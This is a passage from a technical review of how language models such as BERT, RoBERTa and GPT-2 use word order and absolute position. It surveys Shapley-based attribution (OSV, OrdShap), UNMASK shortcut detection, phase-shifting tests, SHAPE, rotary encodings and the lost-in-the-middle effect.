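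They then explained the models' answers on 1,000 sequences that began with a duplicate, such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7. All three kinds of model correctly answer "yes" to these, but for different reasons. For all three, ordinary Shapley values gave equal credit to the first two symbols and none to the rest. OSV also gave credit to the order features of those two symbols in the first two tasks, but not in the third, where order is irrelevant.

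The two interventions gave different results, as they should, for the model that checked only the first two places. The relative-order intervention spread the credit over all eight order features, because moving almost any symbol can push the duplicate away from the start. The two interventions gave similar results for the model that accepted any neighbouring duplicate.

Lu and Datta wrote down which of the 16 features should matter and scored each method by how well its attributions correlated with that list. They compared OSV with two methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the network's input vectors. These methods can score a transformer's word vectors and position vectors separately. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, and they tried it with two baselines for the position vectors.

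| Method | LSTM, all features | Transformer, all features | Transformer, occurrence features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, absolute | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| OSV, relative | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | not applicable | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | not applicable | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled baseline | not applicable | 0.12 | 0.52 |

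The gradient methods' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for saliency on all features. Lu and Datta suggest that a zero position vector doesn't correspond to any valid sequence, and that the path between two position vectors passes through points that don't correspond to any real position. These methods also can't be applied to order in an LSTM, which has no position vectors.

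This is good evidence that OSV can recover a simple rule that a network has learned almost perfectly, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for BERT, whose rules are probably less tidy. The comparison also slightly favours the absolute intervention, because the answer key for the first task marks only the first two order features as important. The relative intervention spreads attribution evenly, which lowers its score, although this is a reasonable answer to a different question.

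Later methods that work inside the network may do better than the gradient methods in this comparison. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs as relevance. The paper points out that earlier versions for transformers assigned no relevance to the position encoding, so some of it was lost. Its own version gives each word and its position separate shares. This version works for learned position vectors like BERT's and for the rotary encoding in newer models such as Llama 3, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

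But their final score for each word adds the two shares and keeps only the positive contributions. That would hide the most important pattern on HANS, where word order contributes negatively to the model's answer. Anyone using the method to check soundness would have to look at the separate, signed shares.

### BERT on HANS

Lu and Datta applied OSV to a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, using every HANS template. They averaged over all the sentences of each template and replaced removed words with random words that could fill the same slot. They explained the probability of entailment minus the probability of non-entailment, so a positive attribution indicates a push towards entailment.

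When the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, the repeated nouns pushed strongly towards entailment, and the order features pushed weakly against it. The table gives the sums over all occurrence features and all order features, averaged over templates:

| Templates | Occurrence features | Order features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment | +1.01 | −0.60 | +0.41 |
| Entailment | +1.26 | −0.37 | +0.89 |

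If BERT used "only" word occurrences, as the abstract states, the attributions to its order features would sum to zero. On the non-entailment templates, they cancel about three fifths of the contribution from word occurrence. In a model that handled order correctly, they would cancel all of it, provided the model classified the random baseline as non-entailment.

The −0.60 is less impressive in light of the entailment templates. In those templates, the real word order supports entailment, so a sound model's order features should push towards it, but BERT's push against it by 0.37. This may be because BERT leans towards entailment when it receives scrambled text with many shared words, in which case restoring the real order would lower the output whatever the sentences mean. RoBERTa showed this tendency when Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar sorted the words of each premise alphabetically.

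If so, part of the −0.60 is unrelated to BERT detecting that the doctors and the lawyers have changed places. The gap of 0.23 between the two kinds of template may be a better measure of how much word order helps BERT distinguish them, though still a rough one, because the templates also differ in their words and constructions.

These figures describe a single fine-tuned model. Accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects varied widely across the hundred BERT runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen, so the order features could sum to a noticeably different value in another run. Lu and Datta also compared the original model with two models retrained to do better on HANS, but they did not measure how much the sums vary between runs of the same training.

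### Negation in film reviews

In film reviews, word order matters mainly for negation. In "not good", the "not" reverses the adjective's meaning, while in "good, not gonna lie" it leaves the adjective unchanged. Lu and Datta tested BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, and StructBERT, all fine-tuned on film reviews from SST-2. StructBERT had extra pretraining on word order.

The reviews contained few suitable sentences, so the test used 3,072 generated from a template, such as "The movie is not good" and "The movie is very good". All four models got at least 99% right, both with and without negation, so judged by accuracy alone, they had all learned negation.

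The attributions suggested otherwise. The order features had high scores in "not bad" in every model. Their scores were lower in "not good", and negligible there in BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta's explanation is that "not" is itself negative in tone. A model can classify "not good" as negative because the tone of "not" outweighs that of "good", without determining which word "not" applies to. This does not work for "not bad", where both words are negative but the phrase is positive.

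If BERT and DistilBERT pay little attention to where "not" stands, a stray "not" after a positive adjective should mislead them. Lu and Datta tested this by adding one of five phrases to each unnegated sentence: "not as expected", "not like the other", "not gonna lie", "never gonna lie" or "never as expected". They also tried placing a comma before the phrase, and moving it to the front. The table gives the percentage right:

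| Sentences | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, phrase at the end | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative, phrase at the end | 96 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Positive, comma before the phrase | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive, phrase at the front | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two models with the lowest order scores were the only two that failed, mainly on the positive sentences, as the attributions predicted. Ordinary Shapley values would not have revealed this weakness, because they do not score word order.

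The controls also show that BERT was doing more than counting negative words. A bag-of-words model would give the same answer wherever the phrase stood, but BERT's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% when the phrase moved to the front. BERT seems to let "not" affect a neighbouring adjective on either side, when it should affect only one. That would also explain why its accuracy fell by nine points on the negative sentences, where it may have treated "bad not gonna lie" as a negated "bad". The negative tone of "not" can't explain that fall, because it should have made those answers more likely to be correct.

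Some of the added phrases are less neutral than Lu and Datta intended. "The movie is good not as expected" is clumsy without a comma, and some readers might see a complaint in it. But RoBERTa and StructBERT classified every positive sentence correctly, so the task was possible. Four models are too few to tell whether the extra training on word order helped StructBERT, especially since RoBERTa did about as well without it.

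### Objections to Shapley explanations

The results on HANS and negation depend on Shapley values being a sensible way to divide a model's output among its features, which many researchers dispute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dilemma about what should replace a removed feature.

One option is to fill the gap with values that are likely given the features that remain. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features the model ignores. For example, "San" makes "Francisco" a likely next word, so "San" would get some of the credit for "Francisco" even if the model never used "San". The other option is to fill the gap at random, which gives no credit to ignored features but makes the model respond to inputs unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers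 who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but showed no bias on the artificial inputs that a popular Shapley method uses.

Lu and Datta chose the second option deliberately, because they want to explain the model rather than the data and consider its response to unusual word orders part of how it handles order. Their reasoning is fair for testing whether a model responds to order at all. It is less convincing for interpreting the size of the scores, because most rearrangements of a HANS pair are gibberish, and BERT's response to gibberish may have little to do with how it processes real sentences. The negative order scores on the entailment templates may be an example of this.

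Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values divide credit when features work together. If a model multiplies several independent features that average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the others. Similarly, both words and their order are essential in the two-word example, and the split between 11/24 and 1/24 comes from the averaging rule and the choice of intervention. The signs of scores, and comparisons between models on the same templates, are safer to interpret than the sizes of individual scores.

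The choice of features also affects the result. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the values of all the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Adding OSV's order features likewise changes the words' scores from 1/2 to 11/24 in the two-word example.

A more radical criticism is that Shapley values can conflict with another definition of importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. It proves that for functions with true-or-false inputs, exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which a relevant feature gets a value of zero. Better approximations can't fix these problems, because they occur even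 when the values are exact.

A small example shows why the criticism is not decisive. Suppose a model calls a review positive exactly when it contains "great" or "superb", each of which appears in half of all reviews, independently of the other. If a review contains "great" but not "superb", the word "great" guarantees the verdict. The absence of "superb" is therefore irrelevant in this sense, yet it gets a Shapley value of −1/8. That value is reasonable as a measure of what made a positive verdict more or less likely, but misleading as an account of what guaranteed it. The proofs also don't show how often the worst cases arise in language models.

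Attribution methods may themselves favour certain words or positions. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model with rotary encoding, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Because there was nothing to learn, an unbiased method should have given its highest attribution to each position about equally often over many inputs. None of the six methods they tested did this. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, a Shapley-based method scored between 0.19 and 0.26 for position bias on BERT, and the plain gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.53.

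At least some of the bias must come from the methods, because different methods gave different patterns for the same networks. But a network trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than others, and a faithful method would reveal that. Kamp and colleagues did not test OSV, so repeating their experiment with it would be a useful check, especially for claims that a model relies on position.

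Chen and Guo are more optimistic about Shapley values. They prove that if a word raises the output compared with its replacement, whatever the other words are, its Shapley value cannot be negative. They argue that a method that behaves properly in such clear cases deserves more trust in unclear ones. The guarantee helps little with word order, because moving a word rarely has the same effect in every context.

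People may also misread the scores. In a study that Kumar and colleagues describe, many data scientists misunderstood the output of a Shapley tool but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Even someone who understands the scores cannot tell from them what a change to the input will do. Lu and Datta's best answer is to turn each attribution into a prediction and test it on new sentences, as they did with "not gonna lie". The accuracy on those sentences is informative even to someone who rejects Shapley values.

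Computation is a more practical limit. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, all 2ⁿ of them for n words. The ten words in the doctors and lawyers pair have 1,024 subsets, and OSV raises this to about a million. Lu and Datta therefore estimated the values from random samples. For the LSTMs on eight-symbol sequences, OSV took about 2,400 model evaluations per input, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values. A HANS template took around five minutes.

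Modern inputs are far longer. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that process images and text, calls the exact calculation intractable for inputs of thousands of tokens. KernelSHAP instead estimates the values by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs for a sample of subsets, and FastSHAP trains a second network to predict them. Lu and Datta say that such approximations can be extended to OSV. Much of the reduction in their own computation came from averaging over sentences with the same template, which ordinary text does not allow.

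### OrdShap

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to separate a feature's value from its position. Lu and Datta had published OSV, which also does this, three years earlier, but Hill and colleagues do not cite it and believe their method is the first.

OrdShap computes a table with a row for each feature and a column for each position. Each entry is the Shapley value of the feature when it is in that position and the other features are in random order. A feature's value importance is the average of its row. Its position importance is the slope of a line fitted to the row. The slope is negative if the feature contributes less when it comes later.

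In the two-word example, "a" gets 1/2 in first place and 0 in second, and "b" gets the reverse. Each word therefore has a value importance of 1/4, with a slope of −1/2 for "a" and +1/2 for "b". If the model ignored order, each word would have a value importance of 1/2 and a slope of zero. OrdShap shows the dependence on order much more clearly here than OSV does, and also shows which word should come first.

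OrdShap's value importances sum to the average output over all possible orders, which is 1/2 in this case, not to the output for the real input. OrdShap therefore can't divide BERT's answer on a particular HANS pair into a part from the words and a part from their order. The slope can also miss a feature that matters only in the middle of a sequence. Because the columns are absolute positions, OrdShap has no equivalent of the comparison between OSV's two interventions.

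Hill and colleagues were mainly concerned with hospital records, where the timing of a test can matter as much as its result. In one case, KernelSHAP gave a routine glucose test a high score, but OrdShap showed that the test's importance came mainly from how late in the record it appeared.

The OrdShap paper's only test on text used IMDB film reviews and a DistilBERT model. Moving sentences to the positions that OrdShap favoured hardly changed the model's confidence, and the paper concludes that the model can predict sentiment whatever the order of the sentences. Because the test moved whole sentences, it does not show whether the model uses word order within a sentence. The full calculation has to cover every order as well as every subset, so OrdShap also depends on sampling.

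### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids most objections about gibberish by editing sentences into other readable sentences. The method looks for shortcuts automatically and then checks whether a model uses them.

First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. It proposed 625 for MNLI. After removing duplicates and faulty programs, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns whose link to a label also held in a separate part of the data, and selected the top ten.

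They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite sentence pairs so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. If the classifier's probability for the linked label reliably fell after the edit, they concluded that it had been using the pattern. The table gives seven of the ten patterns, with average changes that appear to be for BERT:

| Pattern | Linked label | Change, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
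|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
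| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The last pattern in the table had the strongest statistical link to its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true in general, but this pattern is a doubtful example. Its average change was larger than that of some patterns that passed, and only 1% of contradictions contain it, so there may have been too few pairs for a reliable result.

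The overlap results, which come from readable text, agree with OSV that shared words push BERT towards entailment. But 11 to 15 points is probably an upper limit. When one pair matched several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the three overlap effects are partly the same effect. Also, in a check of 100 edited pairs, six no longer had the correct label. If a similar share of the overlap edits broke the entailment, up to about six of the points could come from the model correctly predicting non-entailment.

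Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified patterns to reduce the shortcuts. In their most successful method for HANS, a simple model that takes only the patterns as input is trained alongside the classifier, so that the classifier relies on them less. BERT's score on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

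For sentiment, the method found many words that correlated with the label, such as "stupid" and "brilliant", but no sign that BERT depended on them. This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Pham and colleagues that one important word often predicts the label of a review, because an edit that removes "stupid" without changing the verdict will usually put another insult in its place. Even a model that judges reviews entirely by their individual words would therefore show no sign of depending on "stupid" in this test.

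Each UNMASK edit must preserve the correct label, which makes the edits realistic but limits what the method can reveal about word order. It can show that a model depends on overlap, but not whether the model's output would change if the doctors and the lawyers swapped places. It also finds only shortcuts that a short program can express. OSV tests the effect of word order directly, but it requires scoring the model on scrambled sentences.

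## Tests that shift the position of words

Lu and Datta's last claim is that pretrained models sometimes find a verb's subject by its distance from the start of the input. English grammar has no such rule. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) give the example of "smoking kills". The phrase can come right after "Kim said" or at the end of a long sentence about what most American adults believed in the 1990s. In both places it means the same thing and the verb agrees with "smoking".

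The structure of a sentence depends on how its words are arranged relative to one another. In "the surgeons that the chef owes are short", the word order marks "that the chef owes" as a clause about the surgeons, wherever in the input the sentence begins.

BERT's absolute encoding nevertheless lets it use a word's place directly. With e for a word's vector and p for the vector of its place, the attention that word i gives to word j depends on

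(W_Q(e_i + p_i)) · (W_K(e_j + p_j)),

where W_Q and W_K are matrices that the network learns. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, (W_Q e_i) · (W_K p_j), combines the identity of word i with the place of word j. Training could make this term large when word i is a blanked-out verb and j is the second place, so that the verb takes its number from whatever word is there. Another term, (W_Q p_i) · (W_K p_j), depends on both places and can represent the distance between them. Only a test can show which term a model relies on.

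### Agreement across a relative clause

Lu and Datta tested DistilBERT, BERT-Base, BERT-Large and RoBERTa, all pretrained but not fine-tuned. They blanked out the verb in each sentence and checked whether the model preferred the correct form. The sentences came from templates with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. The clause contained a distracting noun of the opposite number, and it took one of two forms:

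- In an object relative clause, the subject of the sentence is the object of the clause, as in "the surgeons that the chef owes are short".
- In a subject relative clause, it is also the subject of the clause, as in "the surgeons that owe the chef are short".

The subject's presence pushed the models towards the correct verb, and the distracting noun's presence pushed them towards the incorrect one. Order features mattered more than they had in the inference and sentiment models. The word "that" mattered for its position but not its presence. We would expect this of a model that uses the grammar, because "that" marks where the clause begins but has no grammatical number of its own.

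The result for the subject's own order feature was less reassuring. The subject is always the second word in these templates. OSV's absolute intervention can keep it there, while the relative intervention lets it move as long as its distance from the other fixed words stays the same. If the subject's order feature scores higher under the absolute intervention, being second seems to matter in itself. The gap between the two scores was about 0.1 in one construction and no more than 0.05 in either direction in the other.

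Lu and Datta then tested the models' behaviour by putting one of 23 symbols, such as "#" or "?", in front of each sentence. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Model | Larger-gap construction: gap | Accuracy | With a symbol | Smaller-gap construction: accuracy | With a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.12 | 92 | 79 | 91 | 86 |
| BERT-Base | 0.11 | 99 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| BERT-Large | 0.09 | 96 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
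| RoBERTa | 0.09 | 72 | 64 | 71 | 71 |

The paper contradicts itself about which type of relative clause has the larger gap. Its results table labels the columns with the smaller gap as subject relative clauses, which would give object relative clauses the larger gap, but its discussion attributes both the larger gap and the larger fall in accuracy to subject relative clauses. The table is probably right, because the discussion also reports higher accuracy on object relative clauses, which matches the columns with the larger gap, and the paper's opening example of an error caused by a "#" is an object relative clause.

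If so, the models were more accurate on the construction in which they relied more on absolute position. Lu and Datta suggest that this reliance may explain the higher accuracy. A model that favours an early noun will choose the surgeons over the chef, and that choice is correct in all of these sentences.

Adding a symbol changes the input's content as well as the positions of its words, and a sentence that begins with a stray "?" is odd. The construction with the smaller gap is a partial control, because the same symbols didn't reduce the performance of three of the four models there. Oddness alone therefore doesn't explain the drops in performance, although it might have a larger effect in one construction than in the other.

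The gap in attribution is also hard to interpret by itself. The two-word model that needs "a" before "b" uses only relative order, but each of its order features scores 1/24 under the absolute intervention and 1/8 under the relative one. Its gap is −1/12, so a gap of zero is not a natural baseline for a sound model. The size of the gap does not predict which models' performance will fall most either, since BERT-Base had a larger gap than RoBERTa but a smaller fall.

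BERT-Base was still right 94% of the time after the shift. If it had used only the second word, it would have had no number to copy, because that word was now "the". Absolute position appears to be one of several clues the models use, although removing it raised BERT-Base's error rate from about 1% to 6%.

### Shifting only the position numbers

Sinha and colleagues shift the position of a sentence without adding any text. Their test, called phase shifting, adds the same number k to the position of every word, so the input for word i becomes e(w_i) + p_(i+k). When k is 100, the model receives the sentence as if it began at position 101. The words and the distances between them stay the same.

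All the models did poorly when the researchers first tried this, partly because of the special marker at the start of the input. Models like BERT have only received this marker in first place, so shifting it disrupts them regardless of how they handle the words. Performance improved significantly when the researchers left the marker in first place and shifted only the rest. It improved again when they inserted an end-of-sentence marker before the sentence. Pretraining often packs several sentences into one input with this marker between them, so the models have learned from sentences that start late and follow a marker. All the reported results include both corrections.

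The input is still unusual because the model receives a marker in the first position and then a sentence that starts a hundred positions later, with nothing in between. In pretraining, a sentence that started so late would have had other text before it. The researchers left this text out because it could have influenced the model's answers. Part of the damage they measured may therefore come from the missing context rather than from reliance on absolute position.

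The first test measured judgements of grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model was correct on a pair if it rated the grammatical sentence as more predictable. Accuracy fell drastically with the shift for GPT-2, OPT (a family of text generators from Meta) and BART (a model that reads text like BERT but also generates it), but RoBERTa was much less affected. The shift also changed GPT-2's internal attention patterns drastically, and RoBERTa's much less.

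GPT-2 predicted more than 70% of the sentences best when they started at position zero. If starting position made no difference, the best scores would have been spread evenly across the positions. This figure doesn't show how much worse GPT-2 did at the other positions, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence of a problem.

The RoBERTa results are hard to reconcile with the agreement study, in which adding a single symbol lowered RoBERTa's score by eight points. The symbol itself may have caused part of the drop. BLiMP covers 67 kinds of sentence, so its results may also hide a weakness in one difficult construction. Phase shifting the agreement sentences would help settle this, but neither paper reports that experiment.

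Results for single sentences vary too. In an example accompanying Sinha and colleagues' code, GPT-2 Medium continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at the normal positions and with "the" after a shift of ten places. But the shifted input also began with two special markers that the normal input lacked, so the comparison has the same flaw as adding a symbol. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) used the same sentence and found that GPT-2's top choice survived moderate shifts, though it was less stable than in models with rotary encoding.

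### Larger models and fine-tuning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models learn that a sentence means the same whatever position it starts at. They gave OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters six tasks, including pronoun resolution, science questions and inference. The prompts contained either no examples or five.

Accuracy fell on most tasks as the shift increased, and it fell more when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, it fell by 2% to 40%. Larger models were, if anything, more sensitive to the shift. The researchers suggest that a model needs training on words and sentences in many combinations at every position, and that larger models may need more data to learn that position is irrelevant.

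The effect was erratic, though. The 30-billion-parameter model scored highest on a paraphrase task, without examples, at a shift of 300. Sinha and colleagues think pretraining may have left some favourable positions in the middle of the input. Chance could also explain the result. The inference test had only 277 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, and when many shifts are tested, one of them will often beat a shift of zero by luck.

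They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and the smaller OPT models on three tasks, with positions shifted by 0, 100, 200 or 300, and tested each fine-tuned model at all four shifts. Accuracy fell when the training and test shifts differed, so what a model learned at one set of positions did not fully carry over to another.

Models also did worse when they were fine-tuned and tested with the same non-zero shift than when both used zero, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. Performance fell most on CoLA, the grammaticality task. Pretraining had evidently left the later positions less useful for judging short, isolated sentences.

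### Answers in the first sentence

The agreement shortcut uses a pattern from pretraining. Fine-tuning can also create a shortcut based on position, as Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, demonstrated with SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage. They fine-tuned models on only the 28,263 questions with an answer in the first sentence of the passage, and for comparison on the same number of questions chosen at random. The table gives F1 scores on the normal test questions:

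| Model | Random questions | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

BERT scored 85.8 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage, but only 12.1 on the others. It had learned to look for a suitable phrase near the start and ignore the rest.

A model can learn this shortcut without absolute position vectors, and in this case the skewed data mattered more than the encoding. XLNet, which uses a relative encoding, did only somewhat better, and BiDAF, an older LSTM-based network with no position vectors, did worst. A model can recognize the first sentence by its closeness to the edge of the passage, which is a relative position.

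The skew was extreme, and the full SQuAD training set caused no such problem. About a third of its answers are in the first sentence, but BERT trained on all of it scored 88.7 on first-sentence questions and 88.6 on the others. Milder skews occur in real datasets. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) suggests that the way researchers collected MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, may have favoured passages with early answers, because annotators had to judge ten passages for each question.

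In one of several remedies they tried, Ko and colleagues gave each input 384 position numbers, drawn at random from the 512 available and sorted in ascending order, so the words kept their order but not their exact positions. This raised BERT's overall score from 37.5 to 50.5, though its score on first-sentence questions fell by five points.

A better remedy was to supply the shortcut during training so that the model did not have to learn it. If p_i is the probability the model gives to word i as the start of the answer, training used

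p̂_i ∝ p_i · exp(g · b_i),

where b_i is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest, and g is a weight. The bonus already favours the first sentence, so the model can reduce its error only by learning which phrase answers the question. At test time, the researchers removed the bonus and used p_i alone.

With g fixed at 1, BERT's score rose only to 42.2. When the model learned g for each input, g averaged 7.42 and the score rose to 81.6. The larger value probably helped because, under the formula, a g of 1 multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only 2.7, while 7.42 multiplies them by about 1,700, enough to account for a training set in which every answer is in the first sentence. The method works well for a known bias, but researchers have to specify that bias in advance.

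### SHAPE

In *SHAPE* (2021), Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues tried to prevent reliance on absolute position more generally. Each time a sentence appeared in training, they added the same random number between 0 and 500 to all its position numbers. A rule about position 2 is then useless because the second word might be numbered 2 or 400, but the model can still use the distances between words, which don't change. The shift is zero at test time. The method needs no change to the network and almost no extra computation.

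The tests of SHAPE used English-to-German translation and sinusoidal position vectors, which come from a fixed formula rather than being learned. Shifting a sentence changed its internal vectors in a network trained the ordinary way, but with SHAPE they stayed almost identical under shifts of up to 500 places.

Kiyono and colleagues also found that position affected translation quality. They trained networks on groups of ten sentences, then moved the first sentence of a group to the end. That sentence's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 28.8 to 20.7 with ordinary training but only from 28.5 to 27.1 with SHAPE. The sentences came from the training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

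The gains in overall quality were smaller. On the standard data, the ordinary, relative and SHAPE networks all scored about 30.5. When the test included sentences longer than any in training, the ordinary network scored 29.2, the relative network 29.9 and the SHAPE network 29.8. The ordinary network had therefore relied on absolute position, though this hardly showed in the standard test.

SHAPE has not had a comparable test on agreement. It would probably make a model robust to phase shifting, which it trains for. But SHAPE shifts the start of the input along with the words, so the model could still learn to pick out the second word after the start.

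### Relative and rotary encodings

BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT all use learned absolute positions. Designers began to move away from them before Lu and Datta's study. T5 used a relative encoding in 2020, and GPT-J (2021) and PaLM (2022) used rotary encoding (RoPE). *A Circular Argument* (2025) describes RoPE as the staple of language models.

RoPE rotates the query and key vectors one pair of coordinates at a time. As *LeRoPE* (2026) sets out, pair m turns by

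θ_m = b^(−2m/d)

radians per place, where d is the number of coordinates and b is usually 10,000. The first pair turns by a full radian at each place and the later ones much more slowly. Moving both words by the same amount leaves their attention score unchanged, as *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves.

Phase shifting can't detect a shortcut in models with relative position encodings. Sinha and colleagues say their method does not apply to these encodings, because a shift would not change how the model processes the sentence. A model with rotary encodings, which are relative, passes the test by design, so passing is not evidence that it has learned the grammar.

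A symbol in front of the sentence could still cause errors, because it moves every word further from the start of the input. If the input has a start marker, a rotary model could use a word's distance from that marker to learn that the subject is usually the second word.

Models that generate text can also get information about absolute position from their causal mask, which lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. *A Circular Argument* cites research showing that models with this mask can recover absolute position even without a position encoding. For example, the word at place i could spread its attention evenly over the i words available to it. The first word would then contribute 1/i of the result, and a later layer could work out i from that fraction.

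Rotary encoding may also encourage a different error. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, report that in controlled experiments it behaved like a preference for nearby words over a limited range, and that it could impair tasks that require a model to use distant words regardless of their position. A preference for nearby words would favour the chef, whereas the absolute-position shortcut favours the surgeons. The agreement study included no rotary models, so it doesn't show whether either error occurs in them.

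### Position in long inputs

Current models are also sensitive to position in inputs of thousands of words, but this is a different problem. A model that uses the second word as the subject treats position as evidence for its answer, whereas one that overlooks a fact in the middle of a long document may use the right rule but fail to apply it to the right text. A model can have either problem without the other, so its accuracy on long documents is weak evidence of how it matches verbs to subjects.

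In the best-known pattern, called "lost in the middle", models often use information at the start or end of an input better than information in between. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the pattern is clearest when the input fills no more than half of the model's context window, the longest input it can take. In longer inputs the advantage of the start fades, and models do better the closer the information is to the end.

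Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested whether reasoning suffers in the same way. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the remaining space with one of three kinds of text: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or unrelated prose. The nine models came from Chinese companies, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems that the four newest models solved in inputs of about 8,000 tokens:

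| Model | Among worked solutions: end | Middle | Among unanswered problems: end | Middle | Middle, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 98 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98 | 90 | 100 | 44 | 100 |

With worked solutions as filler, the newer models' scores were also much steadier than those of some older models in inputs of 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within four points of their scores at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. Its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% to 8%.

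When a problem appears among other unanswered problems, the models may fail mostly because they correctly solve the wrong one, rather than because they have trouble finding or reading the right text. The last problem in such an input is the natural one to answer. When the intended problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain some of what they call positional sensitivity.

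Unrelated prose gives a cleaner test, and the effect there was mostly small. Three of the five older models scored within four points of their end-position accuracy at every length. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5-7B, the smallest model, which lost about 30 points in inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the bias becomes marginal in practical systems that give a model retrieved documents, because the bias also affects distracting passages at the edges.

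Researchers disagree about the cause. Many have blamed the way rotary encoding favours nearby words, but Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U-shaped pattern in networks with random weights. Before training, each word spreads its attention about evenly over itself and the words before it. Early words are available to more of the later ones, so their influence accumulates from layer to layer. If x is a word's place as a fraction of the input's length, its influence on the final word after H layers is

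ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!.

With one layer, a word's influence is the same at every position. With two layers, it is about 4.6 for a word 1% of the way through the input and 0.7 for a word halfway through. Influence is high at the end because residual connections carry each word's own vector forward from one layer to the next, so the final word always has a direct route to the output.

Chowdhury checked the prediction by measuring how strongly the output of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network responded to small changes at each of 2,048 positions. The pattern was almost the same with and without rotary encoding (rank correlation 0.99). A trained version of the network had the same overall U shape, but with sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

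This is good evidence that the bias can appear without rotary encoding, but weaker evidence about why trained models fail, since Chowdhury does not claim that the measure directly reflects how well a model retrieves information. The *Layer-wise* paper also cites a competing explanation, that the U shape in performance comes largely from the kinds of retrieval that training rewards. The results with unrelated prose suggest that training can largely overcome the initial bias, at least for a single mathematics problem that looks nothing like the text around it.

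## Whether added training examples teach the intended rule

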